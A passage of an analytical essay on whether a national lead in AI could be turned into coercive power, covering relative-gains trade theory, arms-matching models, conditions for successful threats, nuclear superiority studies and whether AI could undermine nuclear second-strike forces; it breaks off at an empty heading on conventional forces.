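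Morrow's argument is a good answer to Grieco, whose formula leaves out a state's response. It is a weaker answer to Powell, because it assumes that B can buy the same strength as A for the same money and have it ready in time. It also assumes that the only harm from matching is the money spent. In Fearon's model, two states that match each other's arms make peace less attractive to both, so a deal that funded an arms race could bring them closer to the point at which one prefers war.

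Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, doubted that security fears would hold back economic cooperation at all after the Cold War. Like Snidal, he thought gaps in gains matter less when there are several great powers. Alliances then shift, so giving up trade with one rival is unlikely to make a state safer. He also expected the relative gains from trade to be small between the countries that threaten each other most, and pointed out that economic conflict can itself make a rival more dangerous.

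Liberman argued that two motives had been confused in some of the earlier evidence for relative-gains fears. A government that restricts a rival's exports may be worried about its security, or may simply want its own industries to prosper. He studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and found that relative gains mattered little in either case.

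The British case strongly supports him. In 1912 Britain began preparing for a possible war with Germany, yet trade between the two had nearly doubled since 1900 and was still growing just before the war. British shipyards used German sheet metal, and Germany was Britain's second-largest export market.

The American case is less clear. Between 1939 and 1941 the United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half, froze Japanese assets and doubled its military spending. It could hurt Japan badly while doing limited damage to itself, because Japan imported about nine-tenths of its petroleum and bought two-thirds of those imports from the United States. These measures look more like an attempt to deprive Japan's military of supplies than a worry about who was gaining more from trade, but both motives come from fear of what the other side would do with its resources. American officials later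 regretted having traded with Japan for so long.

Liberman's reasons are also weaker when only two states matter. If the United States and China are the only countries able to reach the frontier of AI, as people discussing a joint pause usually assume, neither can count on a shifting set of rivals to dilute the other's gains.

### When a large country refuses to trade

*Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models states that can both trade and arm, and finds that one of them may still refuse to trade. In the first of two periods, which is always peaceful, each country divides its income between consumption, savings and weapons. In the second, a dispute breaks out with a known probability. If it does, the countries pool their savings and divide them according to how many weapons each has bought.

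The smaller country has less to lose from such a division and more to gain, so it puts a larger share of its income into weapons and a smaller share into savings. The larger country builds up savings that the smaller one may later take. In the extreme case where a dispute is certain and the countries aren't too different in size, both buy the same quantity of arms. Each then gets half of the pool, though the larger country contributed more.

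Trade makes this worse for the larger country, because its partner's income rises by a larger proportion. In the setting Garfinkel and colleagues use for their main illustration, their formula implies that trade would raise the income of a country nine times its rival's size by about 6 percent, and the rival's by about 84 percent. The smaller country then spends part of its increase on arms. If the size gap is large enough, the larger country gains so little from trade and loses so much in a possible dispute that it does better without trading. When the countries are closer in size, both prefer to trade despite the danger.

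A higher chance of conflict generally widens the range of cases in which the larger country refuses to trade. If there were no chance of conflict, neither country would buy weapons and both would gain from trade, whatever their sizes. This is close to Powell's result, though here it is the stronger state that refuses.

Garfinkel and colleagues show that the result also holds if the countries can settle the dispute without war. Since both dislike risk, they would always settle, but they would already have paid for their weapons and would divide the pool according to who had more of them. The effect shrinks, and in some cases disappears, if the countries expect to trade again later, because a partner that grows richer is then a better customer.

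The early Cold War fits this account reasonably well. By 1949 the United States, which gained relatively little from trade with the Soviet bloc, had designed export controls to hold back the bloc's war potential. American allies began to drop their own restrictions in 1954, after the fear of open war had eased, although the Soviet Union was still a rival.

Garfinkel and colleagues assume that trade doesn't change the probability of a dispute. If trade made conflict less likely, as liberal scholars have long argued, a large country would have another reason to accept trade. Like Morrow, they find that cooperation fails only when the two sides are very unequal. They disagree with Morrow mainly about whether arming in response is enough to preserve a very unequal deal.

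### Can a state arm against a lead in AI?

A state that fell behind in AI might try Morrow's remedy and spend more on its defence. But the lead could make the leader's arms spending more effective, so the follower would have to outspend the leader to stay level.

Fearon's war constraint gives a rough idea of how much more the follower would have to spend. In the earlier case, m is 0.25, c is 0.3 and each state must spend 0.12 of its income on arms. If AI made the leader's arms twice as effective, in attack and in defence, the follower would have to spend about 0.21 to deter an attack, while the leader could cut its spending to 0.08. If the leader's arms were four times as effective, the follower would need about 0.41 and the leader 0.06. At eight times, no amount of spending by the follower would keep the peace. These figures assume that the two states still divide the disputed issues evenly,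 so the follower would become poorer even if the leader never demanded anything.

The same thing happens in the 20–10 deal. If A spends 2 of its gain on arms and each unit is as effective as two of B's, B can match A by spending 4 and still come out ahead. If each unit is as effective as five of B's, B has to spend its whole gain of 10 to match A, so the deal is worth nothing to B.

The leader's advantage might also grow while the follower tries to catch up. A state whose AI speeds up weapons design can replace its weapons sooner, and if its AI also speeds up AI research, its next designs will improve faster still. The leader may have better forces by the time the follower matches its present ones. Buying more tanks doesn't usually have this effect, since a larger stock of tanks does little to speed up the invention of better ones. Morrow's remedy would fail soonest if the leader's AI soon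 sped up both research and weapons production.

But the gap might not keep widening. Followers can copy what leaders have already discovered, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how fast they do it. Armed forces also take time to buy new equipment and learn to use it, so a leader's progress in the laboratory might not reach its troops for years. And if Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about scaling, heavy investment by both sides could eventually help the defender.

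Instead of matching the leader's forces, the follower can also raise the leader's cost of war. Even when the leader's arms are eight times as effective, raising that cost from 0.3 to 0.6 would let the follower keep the peace by spending about 0.18 of its income. At a cost of 0.7, the leader would gain nothing from attacking even if it were certain to win. A follower therefore has good reason to invest in weapons it could retaliate with, provided the leader can't use its AI to find and destroy them first.

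## What turns a technological lead into a threat that works?

A lead in AI begins in the laboratory. It might make a state's weapons more effective, but the state wins a concession only if another government decides to give way. The state has to meet six conditions to get from the laboratory to that concession.

To make a threat work, a state with a technological lead must turn the technology into a fielded capability, which means weapons or other instruments in useful numbers, with people trained to operate them. The capability must beat the target's defences, and the target must be unable to inflict unacceptable harm on the state in return. The target must also believe that the state would carry out the threat and that complying would end it. Finally, what the state demands must be worth less to the target than avoiding the threatened harm.

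Suppose a state demands an island worth 20 to the target and threatens an attack that would cost the target 100. The target thinks the chance of an attack is 50 percent if it refuses and 10 percent if it complies. Refusing would then cost it 50 on average. Complying would cost it 30, which is the island plus a remaining risk worth 10, so it gives way. In general, a target gives way if

(p − q) × H > D

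where H is the harm, D is the value of what it would give up, and p and q are the chances of an attack if it refuses and if it complies.

If the weapon doesn't work or can't get through, H is zero. If the target could retaliate so heavily that nobody expects the state to attack, p is zero. If the target expects an attack whether or not it complies, p equals q. In each case the threat fails, even if the state has met the other conditions.

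A threat with a partial weakness can still work, because a target might yield to a doubtful threat if the harm were large enough. But a state may also be less likely to carry out a more terrible threat. If the harm were 1,000 and the target put the chance of an attack at 1 percent, its expected loss from refusing would be only 10, and it would keep the island.

### The wrong kind of strength

Strong states often fail to get their way with weak ones, as the United States did in Vietnam. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin called this "the paradox of unrealized power". He thought these failures were more likely to come from having the wrong kind of resources for the purpose, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker, than from lacking the skill or will to use them, which was the usual explanation. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons might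 deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

Money makes economic resources easy to exchange, so the owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. A state that can deter an atomic attack has no similar way to trade that ability for leadership of the world's poorer countries. Some resources even become liabilities. For example, weapons suited to striking first may weaken a state's ability to deter. Baldwin concluded that a claim about a state's power means little unless it specifies whom the state is trying to influence and what it wants them to do.

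He also objected to blaming failures on poor conversion, because analysts who do so never have to admit that they overestimated a state's power. Grieco's k has the same problem if an observer can infer it only from what a state has already done. The six conditions avoid this problem only if we judge them before the threat is made, for a particular demand on a particular target. Even a perfectly executed threat of a beating will not move a masochist, so we also have to consider the target's values.

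### Threats need promises

Compelling is harder than deterring because of timing and the need to move first, but also because compellent threats are often harder to believe. Schelling noted that nobody thought Churchill was bluffing when he said the British would fight on the beaches, whereas declaring war on Germany over Poland was a policy decision. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, argue that compellent threats usually serve aims short of a state's vital interests. A threat to start a nuclear war for such an aim is hard to believe and may provoke defiance.

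Part of the difference may be an illusion. In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), Baldwin proposed measuring power by how much it changes the probability of an outcome. By this measure, a state that raises the chance of compliance from 10 to 90 percent has exercised great power, even if the target happens to refuse. Raising the chance from 80 to 90 percent takes little power, but the state will probably get the credit. Deterrence often resembles the second case, because most states are unlikely to launch a nuclear attack anyway.

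Compellence also requires assurance that the coercer will stop if the target complies, which Schelling's general could not easily give when he demanded a mile. A growing lead can make this assurance less believable even as it makes the threat more believable, because whatever would let the coercer enforce one demand would also let it enforce the next. In the island example, the target gives way because it thinks compliance would cut the chance of an attack from 50 to 10 percent. If compliance would cut it only to 40 percent, the target would do better to refuse.

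A coercer can make its promise more credible by demanding something limited, or by withdrawing its forces in stages as the target complies. Armed forces may neglect this side of coercion. Biddle observes that many military professionals are uncomfortable with the idea of violence as bargaining and dislike being told that coercion needs the enemy's cooperation.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those years it wanted the Soviet Union to allow more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, withdraw its troops from northern Iran, accept international control of atomic energy and end its blockade of West Berlin.

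The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and did not give way on Romania or Bulgaria. By the end of 1948 communists controlled both countries, as well as Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union also refused to accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its bombs once international controls were working.

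Soviet troops left Iran in May 1946, after American protests, a complaint to the United Nations, and an Iranian promise of an oil concession. President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. During the Berlin blockade, the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at an atomic attack, although those planes could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year.

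The American lead was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could deliver them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Stalin could therefore retaliate with his army, even without his own bomb. He also had strong reasons to keep Eastern Europe, because Germany had attacked his country through it twice since 1914.

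The United States never gave Moscow a clear nuclear ultimatum while it alone had the bomb, so we cannot conclude that one would have failed. The monopoly does show that a lead can go largely unused. The bomb may have helped deter the Soviet Union from shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin, though Stalin had other reasons to avoid war.

### British steamers in China

Britain got much more from its lead over China in steam-powered warships. The First Opium War began in 1839, after Chinese officials confiscated opium from British traders. Britain wanted compensation, an island and wider trading rights. Its forces included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer belonging to the East India Company. The ship could enter shallow rivers, move against the wind and tow sailing warships.

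After the early fighting, negotiators reached terms in 1841, but both governments rejected them. The next year a larger British force, with about ten steamers, went up the Yangtze. In July it captured Zhenjiang, where the river met the Grand Canal, which carried grain towards Beijing. It then moved on to Nanjing and prepared to attack. In August Chinese envoys signed a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, 21 million silver dollars and access to five ports.

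By then Britain had met all six conditions. It had working steamers with trained crews, and China's forts and war junks could not stop them. China could not attack Britain at home. The fighting had made further threats believable, which fits Schelling's remark that a state often communicates its power to hurt by using some of it. The treaty also gave China some assurance. Britain agreed to leave Nanjing and the Grand Canal once the emperor had accepted the terms and China had paid a first instalment, but it kept troops on two islands until China had paid the rest and opened the ports. These terms were less damaging to the emperor than losing Nanjing and the grain route to his capital.

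Britain had better troops and artillery as well as steamers. The steamers were well suited to coercion because Britain could use them to destroy one fort or block one canal, then stop when China agreed to terms. With the atomic bomb, the United States had few options between hinting at an attack and destroying a city. Britain's assurance that it would stop covered only its demands of 1842, however. It went to war with China again in 1856 and won access to more ports.

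### Does nuclear superiority win concessions?

Britain could seize what it wanted with little harm to itself. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that threats are most likely to work under these two conditions. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions poorly. A state that used them to take a city might destroy it, and would risk sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it, usually to gain something it had long done without.

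Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested this argument in *Standoffs* using 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases.

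Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons brought no measurable advantage. After they allowed for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, the estimated chance of success was 29 percent for nuclear challengers and 41 percent for non-nuclear challengers. That gap could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that nuclear weapons make threats fail.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and reached a different conclusion. He reasoned that the state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, and so would run a greater risk of one before backing down. He counted each pair of opponents once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal won in 14 of 26 (54 percent), and states with the smaller one won in 4 of 26 (15 percent).

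| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One challenger's threat against one target | One state's result against one opponent in a crisis |
| Data | 242 pairs, from 210 threats | 52 observations, from 20 crises |
| States compared | Challengers with and without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed states with larger and smaller arsenals |
| Success | Full compliance without force | Victory in the crisis, with or without a threat |
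| Success rates | 20 percent with nuclear weapons, 32 percent without | 54 percent with the larger arsenal, 15 percent with the smaller |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides count different things. Kroenig took his cases from a catalogue of international crises, roughly 85 percent of which contain no coercive threat, according to Sechser and Fuhrmann. A state can win such a crisis by deterring its opponent. For example, Kroenig counted the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the United States had at most deterred a Chinese attack. The two studies also cover mostly different opponents. Only four of the failed threats by nuclear states on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list had a nuclear-armed target.

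Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, and compared this to a coin flip. The comparison seems unfair to Kroenig, because their own table shows that the superior side lost only two of the other ten, and eight had no winner. Superior states benefited from seldom losing, but in the stalemates they did not get the other side to concede.

Kroenig answered the argument that nuclear threats are not credible by pointing to brinkmanship, in which a state raises the risk of a war that neither side wants. But Sechser and Fuhrmann found little sign that nuclear states use brinkmanship more than other states do. Nuclear challengers made shows of force in 78 percent of cases, and other challengers did so in 74 percent. Kroenig also criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, in which almost nothing except a show of force consistently predicts success, and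 some results suggest that weak states coerce better than strong ones.

Kroenig's result is also statistically fragile. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) corrected an error in how he had grouped his observations and used a method better suited to small samples. These changes raised the chance of finding a relationship at least as strong as Kroenig's, if superiority made no difference, from 0.3 percent to about 7 percent. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between victory and an assured ability to retaliate, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

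Both data sets may also miss concessions that states make before a crisis begins. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, argue that a state with a vastly inferior arsenal will give way early unless doing so would threaten its existence. The weak states that remain in a crisis are therefore unusually determined. This would explain their finding that superiority was associated with victory when arsenals were similar but brought no advantage when they were very unequal. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for these concessions with a model that also estimated whether a state would make a threat at all, and their result hardly changed.

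In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) think both camps rely too heavily on cases in which nobody made a nuclear threat. They found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three at least partly succeeded. The three were the American threat against Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both sides gained something.

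Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help most when it takes the target by surprise. A government that knows about its rival's weapons can avoid a confrontation it would lose, so those that enter one anyway are likely to be determined. Japan had no such choice, because it was already at war when it learned of the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data exclude wartime demands, and therefore the American nuclear threat against Japan, which is the clearest example of a sudden technological lead bringing a concession. But the bomb was not the only pressure on Japan, because the Soviet Union entered the war against it in the same week.

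### The conversion checklist

Following Baldwin, we must ask these questions about a particular demand and a particular target. If the answer to any of them is no, a threat based on the lead will not win that concession.

1. Can the state field the technology in useful numbers, with people trained to use it?
2. Can the fielded capability beat the target's defences?
3. Could the state accept the cost of the target's retaliation?
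4. Does the target believe that the state would carry out the threat?
5. Does the target believe that complying would end the threat?
6. Is the demand worth less to the target than the harm it would avoid by complying?

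## Could an AI lead overcome a nuclear deterrent?

By Powell's reasoning, even a large lead in AI should cause little fear of conquest if the state that is behind can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the illustration with a prize of 100, each side already has half, so a state certain to win a war would gain 50 by starting one. If nuclear retaliation would do 1,000 worth of damage to that state, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 5 percent. A lead in AI would have to reduce the chance of retaliation, or the damage it would do, to make an attack worthwhile.

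The claim that an AI lead brings coercive power is hardest to defend when the rival has nuclear weapons. Such a rival relies on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

Even a secure second strike doesn't protect everything a state cares about. In an interview 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear states depends less on which is stronger than on which cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A state can still press a nuclear-armed rival over lesser matters, but it runs a serious risk if it threatens the rival's territory or the survival of its government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about.

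Winter-Levy also pointed to North Korea, which resists pressure from the United States and South Korea even though their combined economies are about 1,000 times as large as its own. This example is weaker, because North Korea defied the United States long before it had nuclear weapons, as when it seized the *Pueblo* in 1968.

### The claim of a decisive strategic advantage

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a decisive strategic advantage that would bring "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to competition between states in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a similar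 claim. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, it forecasts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, and will sabotage the rival's projects to prevent this.

Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for such an advantage. The leader's military capability would have to leap forward, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The leader would also have to undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that anyone could meet the second condition.

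Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that a state with a large AI lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent. An attacker would have to stop its rival from launching on warning (before the first warhead lands), destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survived. It would also have to overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

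### How few warheads are enough?

Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers and its attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent against each launcher to bring the chance of retaliation below 5 percent.

The chances of destroying each launcher would probably not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker's AI once might fool it everywhere. This correlation would make the attacker more likely to destroy every launcher, but a failed attack might miss dozens. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real weapons. Submarines make the problem worse for the attacker because one boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

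Specialists disagree about whether an attacker must destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. The most common view among academics is that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine-tenths would achieve little. American governments have long favoured "damage limitation", which assumes that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the illustration, if a first strike reduced the harm from retaliation from 1,000 to 100, the attacker could accept up to a 50 percent chance of retaliation instead of 5 percent. Kroenig's argument that superior arsenals win crises depends on a similar difference in expected damage.

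The disagreement is partly about politics, because no technology can determine how much destruction a government would accept. But very few leaders would accept the loss of two cities to win a limited concession. Damage limitation seems more relevant to a government that already expects a nuclear war or thinks its survival is at stake.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and locate every boat at the same time.

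AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from many instruments, such as sonar, detectors that register a steel hull's magnetic disturbance, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, plus others that send pulses of light into the water. He says the light could reveal submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods would give only temporary sightings, so the attacker would still need underwater drones to follow each submarine.

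Today's drones have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A network covering the oceans would need enormous numbers of them, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

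That forecast may be too confident if AI greatly accelerates research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, the field would have made about a century's worth of progress at the old pace. But the attacker would still need time to build and deploy the sensors, and the same acceleration might help engineers make submarines quieter.

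The Cold War shows that one side can have an advantage in finding the other's nuclear forces for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it was never able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

How much an advantage in finding submarines matters depends on what other nuclear forces the rival has. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so an attacker that could find those boats would have overcome the main obstacle to destroying them. Against Russia or China, the attacker would also have to destroy silos and mobile launchers.

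### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which drive between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges. An attacker must find the trucks deep inside its rival's territory and hit them before they move.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and images of the launchers in public parades could be used to train a model. AI could help without finding each truck's exact position, because an attacker could bombard the surrounding area with nuclear warheads, and a smaller area would require fewer of them.

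The defender can use simple countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, driving its launchers faster or moving them under cloud. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but in a crisis the defender could shoot some of them down and move its launchers through the gap in coverage. Lalwani cited an argument by Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that AI could also make military deception more effective.

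These measures matter because a state can adopt many of them without advanced AI. In the earlier war model, a follower facing much better weapons had to spend heavily to match them. Hiding a truck could be much cheaper. But the attacker's advantage would grow again if AI made surveillance satellites cheap enough.

### Disrupting warning and command

An attacker might instead try to stop its rival from ordering retaliation. The United States has more than 150 warning, command and communications systems for its nuclear forces. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or find software flaws that would let the attacker disable warnings and block orders.

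Better AI would help less against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew exactly where it was. A cyberattack would also be hard to test. Trying it on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. The longer the attacker stayed in the network, the more chances the defender would have to detect the intrusion.

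A successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union developed a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. But even a short delay could help an attacker that was about to destroy the missiles.

Speed is especially important when attacking silos, because the defender can launch from them quickly. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. He thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but could make its operators less sure of what they saw. That might delay a launch or frighten the operators into recommending one.

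### Intercepting the missiles that survive

With missile defence, an attacker might not need to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike. If five missiles survived and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of stopping each, it would have a 59 percent chance of stopping all five. The defence would do much worse against a full attack, because it would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour.

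A state facing a rival's missile defences can add cheap decoys, approach from unexpected directions or attack the interceptors. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of thousands of miles, and a state might smuggle a nuclear device into its rival's territory. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a missile defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

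AI could improve missile defences' tracking and help them distinguish warheads from decoys, but Pimpale puts more weight on cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can easily overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

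But that reversal requires the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheaper decoys.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve by automating office work. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production. Pimpale expects some savings there, because engineers do part of the production work and many components are expensive to design and test but cheap to make. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain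 only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

His proposed defence would also put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Because satellites circle the Earth, only some would be close enough to stop missiles from a particular launch site at any moment. Rivals would see the system going up and could respond before it was ready. Pimpale replies that a follower would pay more for each new missile than the leader would pay to defeat it. If he is right, Morrow's remedy would fail because of cost, but his argument depends on production savings that nobody has yet achieved.

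### Weapons nobody has invented

The sceptics' answers to known methods may not apply to a new kind of weapon. RAND's Jim Mitre said in Senate testimony that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans across many abilities, might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, March 2025). His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate with one of its own. A nuclear-armed victim of such an attack would still have its missiles.

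Pruet and colleagues observe that important discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing came as a surprise, and that AI might make more such discoveries. They suggest, for example, that a superconductor that works at higher temperatures could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical for finding submarines. Researchers have used AI to look for such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

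A new weapon would still have to work against every part of a rival's nuclear forces. Geist argues that some of the search problems may take too much computation to solve in practice, even for very advanced AI. Winter-Levy does not go that far, but he expects politics and institutions to slow a state down even if the technical obstacles disappear. A president would have to trust that an AI system had found every weapon, and then order an attack that nobody had been able to test. American leaders held back from such an attack even when they alone had the bomb.

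### How large and sudden must the lead be?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state to reach a certain level of AI would automatically dominate the rest. They argue that dominance would depend on the size of its lead. If capability were measured in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. They doubt that a state could easily gain a large enough lead, since rivals could steal its models or attack its data centres.

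Their opponents reply that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead would become a large one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. That is a good reason to avoid a race, but it is less reassuring to the state that is behind, because its rival might keep control, and if it didn't, the rival's AI could endanger everyone.

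They also use their doubts to revise a game in which states choose between racing and restraint. They lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when both states hold back, so a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. But they leave the payoff from holding back alone at 0. If a decisive advantage is less likely, a state that holds back alone should have less to lose, so its payoff should rise. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but this one matters because a rival's restraint is worth less to a state when holding back alone is less dangerous.

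Winter-Levy thinks the critical question for nuclear deterrence is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than other states adapt. If it does, a rival may be vulnerable for a time. He expects the rival to notice thousands of new satellites or underwater sensors, but it might not notice that the leader had begun using AI to extract much more from intelligence it was already collecting. A hidden advantage like this would be easier to gain and harder to counter. But it would be difficult to use for coercion unless the leader revealed it, and the rival could then start moving its weapons.

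The officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what to expect, and none was confident they could predict it. Many thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether armed forces could adopt AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to someone with a wired jaw at a feast. Retired general Jack Shanahan described decision-makers hearing both that AI would end the human race and that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. This uncertainty is a strong reason for a cautious leader not to attack, but a lagging state still can't be sure that its deterrent will last.

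### Making a rival doubt its deterrent

A state would need to be nearly certain of destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before attacking them, but a much lower chance of success can make the rival doubt its deterrent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival could destroy all its nuclear weapons. The rival would be foolish to attack with an 80 percent chance of retaliation, but the government cannot be sure that its rival makes the same estimate, and it might concede a lesser matter rather than find out. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

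A government that doubts its deterrent might also build more warheads, launch on warning, or let junior commanders decide when to fire. Winter-Levy notes that such measures can protect a deterrent while making an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states confident in their second strike to be less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. If the state leading in AI used doubt to win concessions, it would therefore increase its own risk of nuclear war, which limits how much it could demand before the risk outweighed the gains.

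An AI lead is a less reliable means of coercing a nuclear power than the claim of complete dominance suggests. An attack that depends on finding every nuclear weapon looks too risky on present evidence, while pressure over lesser issues is more plausible. A very rapid and well-hidden advance in AI could change that assessment.

Most states have no nuclear deterrent of their own to lose. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*): the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on an American promise to defend them, which requires the United States to risk its own cities for theirs. Countries such as Vietnam, Indonesia and Brazil have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally committed to retaliating for them. Pruet and colleagues warn that if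 the most useful AI needs far more computing power than these countries can afford, they could risk "military irrelevancy" without some kind of international agreement. Vietnam, which borders China, would have to deter an attack with conventional forces alone.

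## Can an AI lead coerce through conventional war or cyberattack?

A nuclear power would not risk its cities over every reef or border post, so many disputes carry little risk of nuclear war. An AI lead could help a state win such disputes if it made the state's conventional forces much stronger or let the state threaten the computer networks that run another country's banks and power stations.

### How AI could strengthen conventional forces

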